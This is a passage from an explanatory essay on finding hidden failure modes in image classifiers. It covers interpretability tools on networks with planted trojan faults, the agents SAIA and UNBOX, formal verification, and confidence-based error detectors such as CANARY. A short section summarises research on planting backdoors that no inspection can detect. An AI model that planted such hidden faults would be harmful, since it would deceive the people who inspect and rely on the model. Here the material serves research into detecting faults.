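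| Feature visualisation of the label's logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversary | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (uses real photographs) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People could often name an object that caused an error, even though the tool had never received a picture of it. Every tool failed when the cause was a style. Results also varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. With the feature-level adversaries, 98% of people identified the fork, compared with 1% with the version that used a retrained generator. For the strawberry, the figures were 10% and 69%. An inspector can't tell in advance which tool will work, so it makes sense to use several, although all nine together were not significantly better than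 the best one.

Images of the wrong label's logit led to 37% correct answers, while images of the ten internal units that raised that logit most led to 24%. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a fork through many units, each of which also responds to irrelevant things.

The multiple-choice format could make a tool seem more effective than it is. One tool, TABOR, produced little more than noise, yet 45% of people correctly chose jellybeans, perhaps because coloured noise looks more like jellybeans than like the other options. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted faults unusually strongly, so real errors may be harder to find. The tools also started from the label that the network wrongly assigned. That is a fair assumption for a model whose only label is "car", but someone inspecting an ImageNet classifier would have to search 1,000 labels and judge which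 results were errors.

### Real photographs as patches

SNAFUE, the other new tool, replaces generated patches with real photographs, which are easier to describe. It makes ten feature-level adversaries for the wrong label and records the activity they cause in the network's second-to-last layer. It then searches 265,457 photographs for those that cause the most similar activity, pastes the 300 closest matches into test images and keeps the ten that raise the wrong label's score most.

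Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 without planted faults. Pasting a cat into a picture of a photocopier could make the network label the picture a printer, and pasting in red or orange cars made the label "fiddler crab" more likely. When they searched for confusions between similar labels, 6.9% of the 50,000 selected photographs caused the intended error in at least half of the test images. They then tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related things, including sports cars, to study how a vehicle might fail to detect a pedestrian. Only one photograph in 1,000 caused the intended error in at least half of the test images.

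SNAFUE can find only patches that are in its collection, and it may miss some of those. When Casper and colleagues added the four planted patches to the collection, SNAFUE found two of them.

SNAFUE discards a photograph if the wrong label is already among the network's ten highest-scoring labels for it, because a picture of a cicada would not usefully explain the label "cicada". If the network labels a toy car "car", this filter removes the photograph, even though the developer of a driving system wants to find that failure. Without the filter, real cars would probably fill the results. These tools are better suited to finding that a network mistakes a fork for a cicada than to finding that it mistakes a likeness for the real thing.

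### Four secret faults

Casper and colleagues had also planted four object faults that they kept secret, and they invited other researchers to find them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report the guesses:

| Entry | Spoon, "lawn mower" | Carrot, "drum" | Chair, "coho salmon" | Potted plant, "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
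| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct answers, so two entries found all four. The entrants had no list of options, and hardly anyone would have guessed that a chair in an image makes a network label it "coho salmon". This is the clearest evidence so far that inspection can reveal the cause of an error that the inspector did not suspect.

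A second contest used the original 12 faults and new groups of 100 people. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports that RFLA-Gen2 won and beat the earlier record of 49%. The style faults were still hard to find.

Both entries that found all four secret faults compared the faulty network with a normal one. TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that starts from words instead of example photographs. It learns a simple mapping from CLIP's shared space for images and text to a layer of the inspected network. A language model supplies words related to each ImageNet label, and TextCAVs ranks them by how much more they affect the faulty network's score than the normal network's. RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the tool with the retrained generator, also chooses its patches using differences between the two networks' predictions.

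The planted faults stood out partly because ordinary networks don't have them. The developer of a car classifier has no normal version to compare it with. They could use another classifier trained on similar photographs, but if both accepted toys as cars, the comparison would cancel out the effect of "toy".

FEUD, which did not depend on a comparison of this kind, generates a patch, has CLIP describe it in words, then uses an image generator to turn the patch and description into a clearer picture. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) lists some of the descriptions. The one for the fork correctly mentions a fork on a plate, but the one for the apple is "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands".

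### A toy car on a carpet, in words

An inspector can test some classifiers with a phrase instead of a photograph. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers built on CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers. The developer trains the classifier on the lists for photographs, then tests it on toys by giving it the list for "a toy car on a carpet" and reading the score.

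It is not obvious that this should work, because CLIP's lists for images and for text lie in separate parts of the space, even when the text describes the image. Zhang and colleagues write the difference between an image's list x and its caption's list y as g = x − y, and call it the modality gap. If a linear classifier has weights w, the image's logit exceeds the caption's by

w · x − w · y = w · g

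The caption therefore gets the same score as the image if w · g is zero.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the list has three numbers. A photograph of the toy gives (0.6, −0.2, 0.5) and the phrase gives (0.6, −0.2, −0.5), so the gap is (0, 0, 1). If the third number is 0.5 for every photograph, it can't help separate cars from other things, and training that penalises large weights will give it a weight of zero. With weights of 3, 1 and 0, the logit is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 for both the photograph and the phrase, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83.

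Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens for a linear classifier with a suitable loss, as long as the gap is the same for every pair and at right angles to the directions in which the images vary. They found that CLIP nearly meets these conditions. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, the gap for a single pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the overall average gap (1 would mean the same direction). When the gaps were averaged over all the photographs of one type of object, the similarity was 0.94. A prediction about toy cars in general should therefore be more reliable than a prediction about one photograph.

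A program can combine words into many phrases. Three objects, ten surfaces and four materials give 120, and the inspector can look for groups of phrases with unusually many errors. The method also estimates each word's influence by averaging its effect over different combinations of the other words. Suppose "a car" gets an average probability of 0.80, "a car on a road" 0.95, "a toy car" 0.60 and "a toy car on a road" 0.85. Adding the road raises the probability by 0.15 for a car and 0.25 for a toy car, so its influence is 0.20. Adding "toy" lowers the probability by 0.20 without the road and 0.10 with it, so its influence is −0.15.

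Zhang and colleagues tested this on classifiers with known weaknesses. One had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. They report that the method found the groups of images on which the classifiers failed, and that further training on phrases about those groups reduced the errors.

The method would still not find the problem with toys unless someone put "toy" on the list of words. Checking a suspicion takes very little work, however, so a developer could check thousands. The phrase may also be easier to classify correctly than the photograph, because it contains the word "toy", while CLIP may represent a good die-cast model against a plain background as it would any other car. The score for the phrase shows how the classifier treats images that CLIP represents as toys, and it could mispredict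 how the classifier treats the most convincing toys.

### An agent that checks its own explanation

An AI agent can suggest its own words. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model that can also read images to run experiments on a vision model. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, extended it into SAIA, an agent that also tests its conclusions. For the label "car", SAIA would work like this:

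1. It retrieves the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores for "car" and writes a list of features that the classifier might depend on.
2. It writes short programs to test them. One might generate a picture of a car on a road, change the road to a beach and compare the scores.
3. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate language model uses it to describe ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them.
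4. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it gets the images and scores back, looks for what it missed and begins another round.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. But in the check, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent turned to that explanation instead. SAIA usually finishes within four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

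Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with known dependences, including three car detectors that favour cars in the wilderness, in a city or on a beach. They built each of these from two existing detectors rather than training it to have the fault. In the beach model, one detector looks for a car and the other for a beach, and a program lowers the car detector's score if there is a car but no beach. The dependence is therefore a single rule that fits into a short sentence, which is also the form of SAIA's answers. A trained network might instead depend slightly on several things at once, such as roads, shadows and features that have no name.

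Li and colleagues mainly use a predictiveness score. They generate 20 new images from the agent's explanation, ten that should score high and ten that should score low, and calculate the fraction that score as expected. SAIA's predictiveness scores rose over successive rounds and were higher than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, even when the comparison used the best of ten separate runs of such an agent. The improvement therefore did not come just from having more attempts. However, when a language model compared the explanations with the true rule, it picked SAIA's over competing ones only about 60% of the time for the tested models with a strong dependence, where 50% would mean no difference.

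An explanation can be predictive and still leave out half of what the model does. Li and colleagues built ten more models with two dependences each. Five required both conditions, such as a bench detector that favoured wooden benches on beaches. SAIA identified both conditions in four of these five. The other five models needed only one of the two, such as either a wooden bench or a bench on a beach. SAIA found both conditions in only one of these. MAIA did not find both in any of the ten. Li and colleagues think the search probably stops once it has found one sufficient condition. Ten models is a small sample, but the problem would matter for toys. If a classifier labels an image "car" when it contains either a road or wheels and windows, an agent that discovers the road may stop there, and its explanation would not predict the label for a toy car on a carpet.

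### Pedestrians without a crosswalk

SAIA also found dependences in models that people use. Li and colleagues tested it on a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving, and SAIA concluded that the detector relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They checked this on real photographs, where the average score was 0.49 for pedestrians with a crosswalk and 0.07 for pedestrians without one. They describe such findings as previously undocumented. This weakness is serious because people who cross elsewhere are the ones a car most needs to detect. However, the photographs without crosswalks may have differed in other ways, such as showing smaller or more distant people, so the crosswalk may not account for the whole difference.

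This is closer to an unsuspected failure than anything found with planted faults, since nobody had told the agent about crosswalks. But its instructions did list kinds of bias to consider, including settings, lighting, camera angles and the age or race of people in the picture.

The same instructions make SAIA unlikely to report the problem with toys. SAIA must look for features that raise or lower the score while the object is still present, and both groups of images in the check must contain the object. It would therefore compare cars with other cars. It might try a toy as an unusual kind of car, and if the toy scored low, it could report that the classifier scores real cars higher. But a driving system's failure is that toys score as high as real cars, so an agent looking for differences in score would find nothing to report.

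A developer could change SAIA's instructions to ask for objects that are not cars but score highly. Nobody has reported results from such a request.

### A search that needs only the scores

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can start without a car in the picture. It needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on a commercial service that reveals nothing else. It looks for a short description whose picture gets a high probability for the chosen label.

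The first description is "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability s for the label. The program then calculates two quantities:

trend = s − (moving average of earlier probabilities)

intensity = max(0, 0.01 − s)

If s is 0.004 and the moving average is 0.001, the trend is 0.003 and the intensity is 0.006. The program turns these numbers into plain instructions, which in this case state that the description is improving but still needs sizeable changes. One language model uses the instructions to suggest an edit, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words. The process repeats until ten pictures in a row get the chosen label, or for at most 1,000 steps. At about 15 seconds a step on two powerful graphics processors, 1,000 steps take just over four hours.

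UNBOX also keeps the most successful descriptions so that a later edit can't erase a useful discovery. It splits them into single words, draws a picture for each word and records the probability. For "dog sled", the words might include "huskies" and "snow" as well as "sled". UNBOX then returns the five words with the highest probabilities.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared these words with the output of three tools that have more access: CLIPDissect and WWW, which use the network's weights and a collection of images, and DEXTER, which uses only the weights. They tested 30 ImageNet labels on a ResNet-50 and on ViT, a transformer classifier. They measured how well the words matched each label's name and how well they matched real photographs with that label. Random words scored 0.03 on both measures.

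| Tool | Name, ResNet-50 | Name, ViT | Photographs, ResNet-50 | Photographs, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

UNBOX beat DEXTER throughout and matched the names best on ViT, though WWW matched the photographs better on both networks. These are good results for a method with so little access. But the scores measure how well a tool recovers the label's ordinary meaning, while an inspector looking for errors wants to know where the network departs from that meaning. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean that the network has learned a shortcut and the tool has described it correctly.

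The individual findings are more useful here. ResNet-50 often labelled pictures of waves or sea animals as "snorkel" when no snorkel was present. ViT labelled scenes of someone typing as "space bar", whether or not the key was visible, and classrooms as "library". These errors are false positives, as when a driving system labels a toy as a car. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and Carnemolla and colleagues do not report how many of the suggested shortcuts would make the networks misclassify real photographs.

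The researchers tested UNBOX on the waterbird problem. Starting from "a picture of a bird", and with another model describing the successful pictures, UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used these words to sort the training photographs into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Its accuracy on that group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the researchers supplied the true groups. The words were evidently accurate enough to be useful, although fixing the classifier still required the training data.

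UNBOX could come across a toy car while searching for "car", since nothing restricts it to real ones. But it would be unlikely to stay on toys, because the search rewards the highest probability. Once it reached ordinary cars, it would soon get ten correct pictures in a row and stop. Splitting the descriptions into words also makes toy cars harder to find, because "toy car" would become "toy" and "car", and a picture of "toy" might well be a teddy bear. An inspector would do better to read the full descriptions that scored well, not just the final five words.

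### What the image generator and the agent expect

Every conclusion from SAIA or UNBOX depends on pictures from an image generator, which has its own biases. The generator Li and colleagues used almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. They deliberately strengthened this bias while SAIA studied a tie detector that depended on the wearer being a man. SAIA still found the dependence every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the generated people were men, because it had few women to compare them with. Similarly, an agent will find it harder to notice that a classifier depends on roads if the generator nearly always draws cars on roads.

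When Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's requests with blank text, so that the pictures were unrelated to the experiment, the agent noticed in 80% of cases. A toy with slightly wrong proportions would be much harder to notice than an unrelated picture. Generators may also draw toys with bright plastic and fat wheels, which look more toy-like than an accurate die-cast model. A classifier might reject all of those toys but accept the die-cast model as a car.

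Generated pictures can make an effect look smaller or larger than it is in real photographs. SAIA concluded that YOLOv8 detects cyclists better from behind or at an angle. The average scores hardly differed in generated pictures (0.35 against 0.32) but differed much more in real photographs (0.18 against 0.03). SAIA also concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and there the difference was larger in generated pictures (0.22 against 0.17) than in real ones (0.25 against 0.23). A developer should therefore confirm any important result on real photographs.

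Li and colleagues suspect that the assumptions of SAIA's language model limit which explanations it considers. Some of the 130 test models had dependences that went against stereotype, such as an apron detector that favours men. SAIA's explanations of these were less predictive than its explanations of the stereotyped versions, though both improved with more rounds. The language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and a current one would probably generate a wider range of explanations.

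Toy cars are an easy case because a current language model would very likely mention them at once if someone asked what a car classifier might mistake for a car. That answer would be helpful, but it would come from general knowledge and be the same for every car classifier, so the developer would still have to test the particular model. Neither the developer nor the language model would think of the remaining errors, so the search for those has to be guided by the classifier itself.

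### Whether access to the weights helps

Gradients provide that direction in much more detail than scores do, because one calculation gives a gradient for every pixel value, while one step of UNBOX returns a single probability. A gradient search can also produce patterns that have no name. UNBOX works only through language, and Carnemolla and colleagues report that it does badly when a classifier depends on texture or fine patterns of colour. For example, it failed on "howler monkey", where the photographs are full of dense foliage that is hard to describe.

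In practice, tools with white-box access have not made full use of this advantage. They failed on the style faults, which are also textures, because people could not recognise the cause in the images. Both approaches might miss a classifier's tendency to accept toys because their bodywork is shiny.

No reported test compares the two approaches on the same errors, so it is unclear which is better at finding unsuspected ones. Feature-synthesis tools found forks and chairs in a network with planted faults, while the agents found crosswalks and waves in networks without planted faults. The network that labels forks as cicadas would be suitable for a comparison. A gradient search has already led 98% of people to identify the fork. SAIA would generate pictures of cicadas and vary their surroundings, but nothing in that process would specifically prompt it to add a fork. UNBOX starts from a random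 object, so it might draw a fork by chance, but it would stop once it had drawn ten convincing cicadas in a row.

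## Whether any inspection can show that no such failure remains

Tests can reveal a classifier's errors but cannot show that none remain. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common fallacy of concluding that a model is robust because a program searched for an image that fools it and found none.

A test with no errors does support a weaker claim. Suppose a developer photographs 300 toy cars and a driving system's classifier labels none of them as cars. If it misclassified 1% of such toys, the chance of 300 correct results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that the toys were a random sample of those the system will encounter. The result does not cover unusual toys the sample left out, or objects nobody thought to photograph.

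### Proving something about a network

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of a sample. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) defines a specification as a set X of inputs and a set Y of permissible outputs. A network N meets the specification if N(x) is in Y for every x in X. Researchers usually choose X to be all the images close to one photograph x₀, and require the label to stay the same:

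if |x_j − x₀_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value j, then label(x) = label(x₀)

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and ε = 1/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can stay the same or move up or down by one step. This allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits, so nobody could test them one by one.

A verifier works with ranges instead. Suppose the features of Model A, whose logit is 3 · wheels + 2 · windows + 4 · road − 6, can have any value from 0 to 1. For a toy on a carpet, wheels and windows might lie between 0.9 and 1, and road between 0 and 0.1. The lowest possible logit is then 2.7 + 1.8 + 0 − 6 = −1.5, and the highest is 3 + 2 + 0.4 − 6 = −0.6. Both are below zero, so Model A outputs "not a car" for all of the infinitely many combinations in these ranges. If road could reach 0.3, the highest logit would be 0.2 and the proof would fail, correctly in this case, because the model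 does output "car" when wheels and windows are 1 and road is 0.3.

In a deep network, the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit gets −1 to 1. If it handles x from 0 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 1 separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5 in each case. More splitting narrows the range further but takes more time. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, for some networks, any verifier that always reaches an answer takes time that grows exponentially with the number of units. Faster verifiers exist, but they sometimes return no answer.

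In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verification tools on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows the best result by any tool on five sets of image-classifier problems.

| Classifier | Adjustable numbers | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
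|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ResNet, for small ImageNet-style pictures | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 |
| Two ResNets, for CIFAR-100's tiny pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Two transformers, for CIFAR-10's tiny pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Three networks for traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

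Verifiers can therefore prove some things about a full-sized convolutional classifier. But the VGGNet16 problems range from changes to one pixel to changes to the whole image, and some are much easier than others. The transformers are far smaller than those in general use, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 problems. One tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers would eventually like each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

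Developers can also design a network to make proofs easy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters whose scores cannot change by more than the image does. If a score f(x) changes by at most K for each unit of distance between images, its sign cannot change within a distance of |f(x)| / K. With K = 1 and a logit of 1.6 for "car", every image within a distance of 1.6 gets the same answer, so no search for exceptions is necessary.

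But these distances are small. Hu and colleagues report results for a distance of 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values in an ImageNet-sized picture by 0.0026 each, less than one step in 255, reaches that distance. Replacing a real car with a toy changes a picture far more, so a proof about images close to a photograph of the real car does not cover the toy. A developer could start from a photograph of the toy, but if the model labels it "car", the verifier might only prove that the model makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

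### Writing down "every picture of a toy car"

The developer of a driving system would prefer to prove that no picture of a toy car gets the label "car". The proof would require a definition of the set of such pictures that is precise enough for a program to analyse. "Within 1/255 of this photograph" is precise enough because it is a condition on pixel values, but nobody knows a condition that holds for every picture of a toy car and for nothing else. Anyone who had such a condition could use it to recognise toy cars without the classifier.

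An image generator offers a partial solution. It turns a short list of numbers z into a picture G(z), so the developer can define the set as everything the generator draws when each number in z stays within certain limits. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and tries to prove that classifier(G(z)) is "not a car" for every permitted z. *Generate and Verify* (2020) notes that such a proof covers an infinite set of meaningful images, whereas the usual approach covers tiny changes to fixed images. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) extends the idea to a whole category by using a separate generator for each label.

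Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generators to reproduce changes such as fog, blur and brightness in small images, then verified classifiers against those changes. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. If the generator never produces an accurate die-cast car, the proof does not cover one. The generator may also produce images of things that are not toys, so a counterexample could come from an error in the generator. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can look at the counterexample to see which network failed. A successful proof provides no such image, so a gap in what the generator can produce may go unnoticed.

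A generator can also turn two nearby lists of numbers into pictures with sharply different content, as *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) found, so limits on z may not correspond to any sensible limit on what the picture shows. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) restricts its method to fairly low-resolution greyscale pictures and a generator with few inputs.

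The 2026 competition included 21 problems of this kind about vehicles. In each, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, using one number for the distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, or find a counterexample. The pictures are only 32 or 64 pixels wide, and the five numbers vary only within small ranges. The best tools settled 20 of the problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A generator for toy cars would need many more than five numbers to vary the model, paint, angle and lighting, and any carpet or hand in the picture.

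### Faults that someone has hidden on purpose

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can hide a fault that no efficient inspection will detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

Nobody designed an ordinary mistake with toys to be hard to find, and the network learned it from photographs and labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows why this matters by considering deliberate faults that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model a rule from those labels, an inspector with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule.

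Inspectors may still miss some learned faults. Kaneko assumes that the inspector already has examples of inputs that trigger the fault and inputs that do not. An inspector with a set of toys that the model labels "car" could learn to predict which other toys it will label that way, but nobody has such a set for a failure they do not suspect. Kaneko's result therefore does not guarantee that inspectors will find ordinary faults, although the cryptographic result is no reason to stop looking for them.

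### Confidence as a warning

If some failures are likely to remain, a developer can add a check that runs on each photograph as it arrives. The check does not require a list of failures in advance, because it assesses only the current photograph. The system can then withhold any answer that looks unreliable. A museum's program could send the photograph to a curator. A driving system cannot wait for a person, but it could use a distance sensor to detect that the "car" is ten centimetres long.

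The standard check is maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the model gives to any label:

MSP(x) = max(p_1, p_2, …, p_K)

The system accepts the label if the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reaches a threshold and otherwise withholds it. In the earlier "cat", "car" and "frog" example, the MSP was 0.87, so a threshold of 0.9 would withhold the answer "car". For a model with a single sigmoid output p, the two probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the check uses the larger.

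Model B gives the toy on a carpet a probability of 0.95 for "car", so the toy passes the check. It gives the real car on a road the same probability, so any threshold that stopped the toy would also stop the real car. Model A gives the toy 0.27, which is a confidence of only 0.73 in "not a car", so the check withholds that answer. The check also withholds the answer for the real car on a lawn. It measures how far the score is from the boundary between labels, and a toy with the features that the model associates with cars can score far from that boundary.

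A developer might instead try to detect unfamiliar images, those unlike the training photographs. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, distinguish this from predicting errors, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Suppose a classifier trained on real cars labels a toy "car". That label is an error for the driving system but not for the museum. A detector of unfamiliar images would give both the same warning, because the image is equally unfamiliar in either use. An error predictor should warn only the driving system, so someone has to supply labelled examples that show what counts as an error.

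### CANARY

CANARY, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, introduced in October 2026, combines the MSP with a check on the features behind it. It leaves the classifier unchanged and works in four steps:

1. It records the values in the layer before the logits for all the training images that the classifier labels correctly. In one transformer, ViT-B/16, each image has 768 such values.
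2. It finds the 512 directions in which these records vary most and removes them. Shin and Kim's experiments suggest that the MSP already reflects most of the useful information in those directions. What is left is called the residual.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th closest residual among training images with the predicted label. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that label.
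4. It converts this distance and the MSP into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparison with correctly labelled validation images, and combines them:

S = w · ln(s_m) + (1 − w) · ln(s_r)

A low value of S is a warning that the classifier's answer may be wrong. Shin and Kim choose the weight w so that S best ranks the classifier's right answers above its wrong ones on the validation images. For the ImageNet classifiers, w ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

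Suppose w is 0.8 and a toy and a real car both have an s_m of 0.6. If the real car's residual is typical, with an s_r of 0.5, its score is −0.55. If only 2% of the validation images have a more unusual residual than the toy's, the toy's s_r is 0.02 and its score is −1.19. CANARY would rank the toy as less reliable, although the two have the same MSP.

Shin and Kim tested five classifiers on 77 collections each: 75 sets of artificially corrupted photographs, ImageNet-A's difficult photographs and ImageNet-R's renditions. On their main measure, CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations. Its improvements were small, and its shortfalls in the other three were tiny. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. It includes fDBD, an older method based on the distance to the boundary between labels.

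| Classifier and images | MSP | CANARY | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-A | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.699 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-R | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.856 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-A | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-R | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.853 |

CANARY's main advantage is that it hardly ever does worse than the MSP, whereas fDBD did worse in most of the 385 combinations. But on renditions, the images closest to toys, fDBD was better for all three of these classifiers. ImageNet-R also uses the museum's standard, so a method that scores well on it rates "jeep" as a reliable label for a toy jeep, and a driving system would need to reject that label.

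Shin and Kim state that CANARY cannot catch a confident error if the image is typical of the wrong label. An accurate die-cast car against a plain background may be such an image. CANARY could still flag a toy with odd plastic or proportions if the network's features capture the difference and the residual retains it.

### FailSAE

FailSAE, from September 2026, learns from examples of a model's errors. Ma and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on an inner layer of CLIP. For each image, they pass the 300 strongest features to a small network, which classifies CLIP's answer as correct, wrong on an ordinary image, wrong on a corrupted image, or wrong because of a deliberate attack. They train the autoencoder first, then the small network, then both together to make the features more useful for predicting errors.

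On ImageNet, FailSAE separated right answers from wrong ones with 80.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.814, compared with 79.4% and 0.776 for SuperMentor, the best of the other methods tested. On the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, its AUC was 0.939. These figures aren't comparable with CANARY's, because the classifiers and test images were different. FailSAE also makes many errors. On ImageNet, a threshold that correctly sorts 95% of one group (right or wrong answers) still missorts 64.6% of the other.

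CLIP's active features differ somewhat when it is wrong. Among the 1,000 features that were active most often, 703 were specific to particular labels when CLIP was right, but only 586 when it was wrong on ordinary images. With corrupted pictures of sports cars, a feature for open two-door convertibles was no longer among the most active. An accurate toy convertible might well activate that feature strongly, in which case this sign of an error would be missing.

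The corrupted images contained noise, blur, spatter or altered colours, and Ma and colleagues built the training and test sets in similar ways. The results therefore show that FailSAE can recognise further errors of the kinds it was trained on. A developer could add photographs of toys, marked as errors, to the training set, but would first have to suspect that the car model misclassifies toys. The table compares what the three checks need before use.

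| Check | Needed in advance | Examples of errors needed? |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | The model's probabilities and a threshold | No |
| CANARY | Inner activity, plus labelled training and validation images | Yes, but only the model's errors on ordinary validation images |
| FailSAE | Inner activity, plus images on which the model was right and wrong | Yes, including errors on corrupted and attacked images |

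### What standards for road vehicles ask

Carmakers already have to decide when a system is safe enough to release without proof that every failure is gone. ISO 21448 (2022), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. An example would be a driving system that brakes hard because it misclassified a toy as a car.

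The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, which closely matches the distinction between suspected and unsuspected failures. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for instance through long road trials and simulation. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which is a weaker claim than saying that no hazardous scenario remains. They also monitor vehicles in use so that they can add newly discovered problems to the known ones.

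ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in road vehicles. It covers topics such as training data, testing and monitoring during operation. It also calls for an assurance argument, which is a structured case that connects safety claims to evidence.

Inspecting the network's internals could plausibly contribute to an argument that no shortcut remains. If the developers found signs that an empty road is enough to produce "car", they could add that scenario to the known ones, test it on real photographs and report both the prediction and the result. A list of features would be much weaker evidence, because two autoencoders trained on the same network can produce substantially different lists.
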